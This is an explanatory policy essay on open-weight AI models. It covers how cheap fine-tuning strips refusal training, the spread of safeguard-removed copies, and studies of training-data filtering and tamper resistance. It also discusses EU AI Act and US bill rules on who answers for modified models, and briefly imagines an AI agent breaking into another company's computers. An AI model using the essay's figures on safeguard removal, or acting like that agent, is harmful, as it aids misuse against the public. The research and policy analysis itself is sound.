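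Websites that distribute models can act faster than courts. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down an altered model that imitated the singing of Xi Jinping, China's president. Hugging Face staff cited a clause on political use in the licence of one of the model's components. But such enforcement is inconsistent. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 models on the site that lacked safeguards and found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of them as breaching its content policy.

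### Refusal training and the trade in altered copies

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a harmful request but leaves intact the knowledge the model would need to answer it. Recent work, including *TamperBench* (2026), finds that modest fine-tuning can undo refusal training.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove a model's safeguards. They don't need the skill, though, because other people publish models with the safeguards already removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose safeguards had been deliberately removed between January 2024 and March 2026. Production rose from about 89 models a month to about 338 after the work was automated in late 2025.

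Most of the people who alter models are not the ones who spread them. When 10a Labs collected its data, other users had made 8,164 compressed versions that run on ordinary computers, about 2.4 for each original. Three accounts produced 52% of these, and one of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Closing a few accounts is unlikely to be an effective control, because copies remain under other accounts and on other sites, and anyone who has one can upload it again.

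10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that used or recommended such models. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, such as those for fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve either honest or harmful purposes. These figures show that such applications are available but don't measure how much damage they do.

Developers have also tried "unlearning", which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), these techniques have tended to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and small amounts of fine-tuning have brought it back. This is a reason to intervene before the model learns the material.

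### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Filtering removes selected text from the data before training. A model trained to refuse still has the relevant knowledge, so an attacker only has to change its behaviour. An attacker would have to teach a filtered model the subject, which should take more data and computing power. But filtering also withholds that knowledge from virologists with legitimate questions.

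O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained some on all the data and others on data from which they had removed biology documents that could be relevant to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. A more selective version passed the flagged documents in the final stage to a second AI system, which put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

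The filtered models did much worse on questions about this kind of biology, and no better than chance on one version of the test. They showed no loss of unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had filtered out. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid the best of the other safeguards they tried. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own records is therefore unlikely to undo the protection by accident.

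Filtering did not help when someone supplied the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. This matters because many AI systems can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone with a search tool could read the source without the model. That is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the model can combine and explain many sources that a novice would struggle to follow. A second safeguard, added after training, made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

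The tests measured knowledge that experts consider relevant to biological weapons, not the ability to make them. They were also multiple-choice, and in the original set a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone, so their results are more reliable than those from the original benchmark would have been.

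### How the result has held up in 2026

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a round of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs roughly $50. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. For some attackers, those may be bigger obstacles than the cost.

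Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Developers of such models already use filtering as a safeguard. The makers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The team trained models of up to 3 billion weights without viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, and the loss was greater in larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored their performance for about $80 at most.

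A second team, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), questioned in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* whether filtering had made the *Deep Ignorance* models more resistant to tampering at all. When they attacked the published models in a different way, the filtered model reached 69.3% accuracy on the questions it was being trained on, compared with 68.9% for an unfiltered one. They also made the unfiltered model slower to learn than the filtered one without removing any data. They conclude that filtering may have "little to no" effect on resistance.

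That conclusion is a little stronger than their results. On questions that the models had not trained on, the filtered model still scored lower, at 54% against 60%. With only three runs of each, the gap could be chance or a real remaining advantage. Either way, an attack that O'Brien and colleagues had not tried removed most of the difference. A safeguard for published weights has to withstand attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

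Other researchers are trying to improve on filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing individual words or fragments, so that developers lose less of an otherwise harmless document. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeatedly train the model to do badly on the unwanted subject while it learns everything else. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In their largest model, with about 1 billion weights, an attacker needed 20 times as much fine-tuning to restore the lost performance as with filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it may grow further with size.

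Even so, the attacker needed only about 2 million tokens, or one ten-thousandth as much text as the model was originally trained on. In the same experiments, filtering alone failed after 0.1 million tokens, although the *Deep Ignorance* models had withstood 300 million. The two teams used different subjects, model sizes and definitions of recovery. A claim that a safeguard withstands a certain amount of fine-tuning therefore means little without the details of the test.

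### One alteration, many copies

Removing the additive from industrial alcohol means treating every gallon, but once one person has removed the safeguards from a model, everyone else can copy the result.

Suppose that it costs $80 to reverse the protection in one batch of a chemical, and that a batch supplies one user. Suppose also that it costs $80 to reverse the protection in a model, which is about the most that Maiwald and colleagues needed. Leaving aside the tiny cost of a download, the figures are:

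| Users | Chemical: total cost | Chemical: cost per user | Model: total cost | Model: cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| 100 | $8,000 | $80 | $80 | $0.80 |
| 10,000 | $800,000 | $80 | $80 | $0.008 |

The two protections are equally strong against a single user. But one person can reverse the model's safeguard for $80 and share the result, so among 10,000 users the cost is less than a cent each. A safeguard that was 20 times as expensive to reverse would raise that to 16 cents. To keep the cost at $80 each, reversal would have to cost $800,000, and one person willing to spend that much and share the result could still supply everyone.

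Bootleggers in the 1920s lowered their costs by processing alcohol in bulk, but they still had to treat and transport every gallon, and the police could seize it. Copying a model does not deplete the supply, and a raid on one holder leaves everyone else's copies intact.

A model without safeguards could plausibly have ten thousand users. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reported an average of 15,461 downloads per model. However, a few very popular models raise that average, including one with about 20 million downloads, and one person may download a model several times, so the typical model probably reaches far fewer people.

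Users also need a computer that can run the model. 10a Labs found that 41% of the altered models and copies had between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that suits laptops and home computers. The most capable open-weight models are much larger, and most individuals would have to rent machines to run them. The rental cost falls as hardware improves, and it is the same for honest users as for those who misuse the models.

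### Testing a model as an attacker would use it

If developers cannot rely on safeguards to survive, they can test what a model could do without them, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch. They trained copies of gpt-oss-120b to comply with harmful requests and to perform as well as possible in biology or in hacking.

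The model almost stopped refusing requests and kept its other abilities. It improved substantially in biology, partly because it now answered questions it had previously refused. It still scored below o3, a model OpenAI hosts, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. Extra training in hacking made little difference, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

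This kind of test is much more informative than checking how often the released version refuses, because an attacker will alter the model before using it. OpenAI had an interest in a favourable result, but it also had the non-profit SecureBio run some of the biology tests. On average, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on those tests and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1, then one of the strongest open-weight models.

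The result describes what OpenAI could get the model to do in 2025. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was limited and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out. Years after the release, people may also find better ways to train the same weights or better software to use with them. A developer that hosts a model can repeat the test and respond, but one that publishes the weights needs to leave a safety margin for later improvements when it releases them.

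The study also found little benefit from OpenAI's filtering of the training data for gpt-oss. The company had removed some hazardous text and roughly halved several sets of biology data, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it. Casper and colleagues think filtering works better when it covers a whole scientific field than when it covers a narrow topic or an attitude such as willingness to refuse.

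### The case for releasing weights

Some of the best evidence about safeguards exists because developers published their models. Rosati and colleagues could challenge the *Deep Ignorance* results because anyone can download the paper's models. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

Open weights also make users less dependent on a few companies and governments. A business using a downloaded model would have kept working when Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June 2026. It can also keep confidential records on its own computers and adapt the model without asking permission. Smaller companies that could never afford to train a model can build competing products on a published one, which limits what the largest developers can charge.

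*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting release would be misdirected, because customers can also use fine-tuning to remove safeguards from hosted models. This is true of hosted models that offer fine-tuning, but the company running them can stop the attempts it detects, which it cannot do once a model's weights are published.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes the middle position that developers should build safeguards into a model before publishing its weights, though it concedes that the methods for doing so are at an early stage. On the evidence available in 2026, developers can't yet meet that condition for a model with seriously dangerous abilities, because no published method has reliably withstood a determined attacker. For a model without such abilities, it hardly matters whether the safeguards hold. The decision to release therefore depends mainly on what the model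 could do without its safeguards.

### Whether added risk should be the test

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to the High level, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well.

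The second question is how much risk a release adds, known as its marginal risk. Supporters of this test argue that a release does harm only if it gives people something they could not already get. If an equally capable model is on Hugging Face, they say, withholding another protects nobody and deprives honest users of any advantages it had. Wallace and colleagues probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because they gave their own model extra training for the comparison but did not give its rivals the same training.

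They also warn that small increases can add up. Suppose developers agree not to publish any model that scores more than 5 points above the best open-weight model on a test of dangerous knowledge. If ten releases in a row each score 4 points higher than the last, every one passes, and the best open-weight score rises by 40 points. A fixed limit would eventually stop this if every developer capable of reaching it observed it.

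The estimate of a new open-weight model's added risk also depends on what counts as an existing source. A hosted model that refuses most dangerous requests and reports suspicious customers is less useful to an attacker than one that runs privately without safeguards, even if the two score the same. Comparing the new model with hosted ones would therefore understate its added risk. Comparing it only with other open-weight models avoids that mistake but lets the least cautious developer in any country raise the baseline for everyone else.

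Added risk is a reasonable test for a developer whose model is no better than those already available, but it is less useful to the leading developer, whose model will become the next baseline. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, starting with limited access so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses before it publishes the weights. A leading developer that did this could still keep the weights private.

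## The EU AI Act and US bills: who answers for a modified model

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, a stranger fine-tunes away the safeguards and posts the altered copy, and someone else uses that copy to write malware. A law could hold the malware's writer responsible, as well as the company, the stranger or the website that hosts the copy. The European Union has given a partial answer under its AI Act, a broad 2024 law. Members of the US Congress proposed other answers in late 2026.

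### Duties along the EU supply chain

The AI Act calls whoever puts a general-purpose AI model (roughly, a foundation model) on the EU market its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not count, however much computation its training took.

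Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give other documentation to companies that want to build the model into a product. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on someone else's model is responsible for the chatbot, while the provider remains responsible for the model. The chatbot company relies on the provider's documentation much as a food processor relies on the label on a preservative.

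The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of such models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them with adequate cybersecurity. Free, open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties, partly because their weights and design are already public.

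A foreign developer can avoid these duties by clearly barring others from distributing or using its model in the EU. If a company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway, the company becomes the provider. This closes one route for displacement, at least for companies that the EU can enforce its rules against.

Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under the code, providers of models with systemic risk should assume that people will attack their safeguards, and should make those safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they release the model. They should also leave a safety margin in case the model's capabilities improve after the assessment or people get round the safeguards. No safeguard on an open-weight model has yet reliably met that standard,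 so the provider of such a model would probably have to show that its risks are acceptable even without safeguards.

### The first months of enforcement

The duties on providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Until then, its AI Office, which supervises the models, relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

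The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, describes the earlier approach as very cooperative. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

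An open letter reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Its signatories also wanted the EU to be able to check what providers declare about their models, including how much computation they used. The stricter duties depend on that figure, which an inspector cannot measure in the finished model.

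Companies that build on a model can now report its provider to the AI Office if they think the documentation or cybersecurity falls short. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes this channel alongside others for the public and for whistleblowers. The channel could be useful because a software company depends heavily on what the provider tells it, whereas a factory can test a drum of acid for impurities. However, it helps only downstream developers who want a safer model.

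### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act recognises that modifying a model can produce another model, but it does not specify when the modifier takes on the provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training. The guidelines are not binding on providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

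If the original model has no systemic risk, the modifier's duties cover only the modification, so the modifier can add details of the changes and the new training data to the existing documentation. If the original has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models and must notify the Commission.

Many developers do not disclose how much computation they used. If a modifier cannot reasonably know or estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

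The substitute threshold can be much stricter than the original rule. If a model was trained with 10^26 operations, the original rule makes a modifier a provider at a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10^25. A modifier who cannot estimate the training computation becomes a provider at 3.3 × 10^24, a tenth as much. A developer that keeps this figure secret can therefore leave companies that modify its model with more legal duties.

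Even the lower figure is far above what ordinary fine-tuning uses. If a model with 100 billion weights took 10^25 operations to train, its developer would have used about 17 trillion tokens, by the common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per weight for each token. A modifier would need about 5.6 trillion tokens to pass the one-third mark.

| Work on the model | Operations | Share of the threshold |
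|---|---|---|
| Modification at the one-third threshold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning that uses 1% of the original computation | 1 × 10^23 | 3% |
| Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens | 1.8 × 10^20 | 0.005% |
| Fine-tuning on 1 million tokens | 6 × 10^17 | 0.00002% |

The 1% row is a high estimate, since Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than that. The 300 million tokens match the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtered training data. That attack would have taken about 1.2 × 10^19 operations on the study's much smaller model, which Maiwald and colleagues priced at roughly $50. At the same price per operation, someone would have to spend about $13 million on the larger model to become its provider. Fine-tuning it on a million tokens, which can be enough to override refusal training, would cost a few dollars.

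### What an amount of computation misses

Quantity thresholds make sense for chemical weapons precursors because twice as much precursor makes about twice as much weapon agent. The harm from fine-tuning a model does not scale this way with the computation used. A modification that removes a model's safeguards is just as dangerous if it takes little computation, and more people can make it.

The Commission's threshold is easier to defend for duties on copyright and documentation. Someone who uses a third of the original computation has probably added a lot of data, and rights holders may want to know where it came from. The threshold is also relative, so it treats large and small models alike. A fixed limit would apply sooner to people who modify large models, because the same fine-tuning data takes more computation on a larger model.

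The Commission accepts that computation is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, but it wanted a test that many small companies could apply easily. It acknowledged that few modifications might currently cross the threshold and described the rule as mainly forward-looking. The Commission may change its approach, since LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of compute thresholds among the year's priorities, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex.

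The European Commission could in principle treat a small but dangerous modification as significant, because the one-third threshold is only an indicator. But the Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, when they pass that threshold, so a person who removes safeguards has little reason to expect the AI Office to contact them.

The website that hosts the altered copy isn't the provider either. In the Commission's example, the provider is the developer who uploads a model, not the company that runs the repository. The original provider remains responsible for the model it released and, if that model has systemic risk, must consider what others might do to it. But under the guidelines, nobody has to test or document the changes to an ordinary altered model on Hugging Face.

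The rules may apply differently to fine-tuning on a hosted service. The Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who modified a model. If a customer supplies the training examples but the company keeps the weights on its servers, the company may count as the modifier and keep its duties as provider.

### Regulating the modifier or the host

If voluntary guidance and rules for the original developer still left some modifiers able to raise risk to an unacceptable level, Williams and colleagues would require those modifiers to take steps such as testing the altered model for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents. This trigger is much more closely tied to harm than the amount of computation used. But modifiers may not know that a change has made the model dangerous until they have run the tests the duty would require, so a simpler trigger, even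 an imperfect one, would still be needed to determine who must run them.

Another option is to regulate modifiers by the purpose of the change. Williams and colleagues cite a UK bill to criminalise AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. The EU has also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate such material, or sexually explicit content without the subject's consent. Such rules apply regardless of the amount of fine-tuning. They suit uses that are almost always harmful, as a broad ban suits designer precursors. A model that no longer refuses questions about computer security is harder to classify, because professionals use such models too.

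A government could also regulate the websites that host models, since there are few large ones. A host could record which model each upload was derived from, check uploads advertised as lacking safeguards, and remove those that the law prohibits. A legal duty might improve on Hugging Face's inconsistent enforcement of its own policy, but uploaders could move to a site in another country or share files directly.

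### Making the original developer pay

Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, can encourage caution without a list of required safeguards. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a template bill that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning that a victim would not have to prove that the model was defective.

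The bill directly covers altered copies by making a developer that releases weights liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any derivative model for five years after the release. In the malware example, if the harm was catastrophic and foreseeable, the victims could sue the company that published the weights, even though a stranger removed the safeguards. The stranger may be anonymous or bankrupt, so suing the company would often be the victims' only realistic chance of compensation.

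A second model bill, also from the Future of Life Institute (2026), would treat advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers, except where a third party has substantially altered the model. Much would depend on how a court interpreted "substantially". If a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning were enough, the developer could lose its status as manufacturer because of the change it had most reason to expect. If only extensive retraining counted, the developer would remain the manufacturer of most altered copies.

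Both bills provide for joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full sum from any liable party. If a court divided a $100 million loss equally between two developers and one had no money, the other would have to pay the full $100 million. This protects victims but makes it riskier to supply a model to a financially weak company.

Liability also works poorly when nobody can trace the harm to a particular modification. A developer that could be sued for catastrophic harm from copies it cannot monitor or recall might stop publishing weights, which would hurt legitimate users. Supporters of strict liability could reply that a developer should not publish a model if it cannot bear the cost of foreseeable disasters. This is persuasive for models with seriously dangerous abilities, but the threat of lawsuits could also deter developers from publishing less dangerous ones.

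### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A rule for downstream companies can also change how much safety work the original developer does. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, compares AI companies with restaurants and their suppliers. If the law made restaurants inspect every ingredient but placed no duties on large suppliers, the suppliers might relax their checks and leave the work to the restaurants.

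The comparison illustrates a mathematical result from *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). In the paper's model, a developer chooses how safe to make an AI system, and a specialist company that adapts it can then make it safer. The two firms agree in advance how to split the revenue. In the version with the simplest proof, revenue rises in proportion to safety, while each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

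Suppose that revenue equals the final level of safety, each firm's cost equals the square of its contribution, and they split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25, because beyond that point a little more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The table shows what happens under two rules if the split stays the same:

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
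|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist must reach 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the second rule, the developer can skip safety work, because it knows the specialist will do all of it rather than leave the market. The specialist complies because it still makes a tiny profit, and the product ends up slightly less safe than before. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by up to a quarter. A minimum above 0.5 can't lower safety, because the firms would have reached 0.5 without a rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will reduce safety in this way whenever costs have this form and both firms receive part of the revenue.

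The third rule makes the product safer and both firms richer. Each firm is willing to invest more if it can rely on the other to do the same, and the law provides that assurance. This helps explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

The result assumes that customers pay for safety, that both firms know each other's costs, and that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum perfectly. The main proof has only one specialist, though the same effect appeared in a simulation with three. If customers couldn't tell how safe a product was, the developer might have little reason to invest in safety even without a rule, and so less investment to withdraw.

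Most importantly for open-weight models, the specialist in Laufer's analysis can add safety but never remove it, so the result applies to a company that adapts a model for hospitals but not to someone who strips out its safeguards. Laufer also points out that the analysis does not measure any existing law or show whether audits, liability or taxes would work best.

The EU can already enforce its duties for model providers, but it has postponed its rules for high-risk applications to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It therefore does not currently fit the case in which regulation backfires. The research is a stronger warning against proposals to regulate only the uses of AI and not the original developer.

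### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three substantial proposals before Congress by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, so each applies first to the original developer. The proposals are less clear about who would answer for a modified copy.

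Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act comes closest to defining when a modification counts. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version covered foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later substantial modification. The July text defined the developer as anyone who had trained or started to train such a model. Trahan has since revised the bill.

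Adding the computation together would cover a model trained in stages. If one company used 9 × 10^25 operations and another added 2 × 10^25, the total would pass the 10^26 threshold, even though the second company used less than a third of the original amount. The second company would presumably count as the developer, since its training produced the covered model. But if someone used little computation to remove the safeguards from a model already above the threshold, it is uncertain whether they would have "trained" it or whether the original developer would be responsible for the result. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so even if this were settled, the bill alone would not require the altered model to be safe.

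Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues do not describe a separate rule for people who modify a model after approval. If the regulator tested only the version the developer submitted, and not one with its safeguards removed, approval would provide little assurance about altered copies.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on liability. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced its outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and followed it with a discussion draft. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. The liability rule suits the case of an AI agent that breaks into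 another company's computers while doing an ordinary task. It suits the malware example less well, because the altered model did what its user intended, and a court would also have to decide whether it was still the original developer's model.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin, and any weights developers published in the meantime would remain available. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October that Trahan has also proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

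None of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws. A state could therefore adopt the Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill and hold developers responsible for catastrophic harm from altered copies of their models, even if Congress did not decide who is liable.
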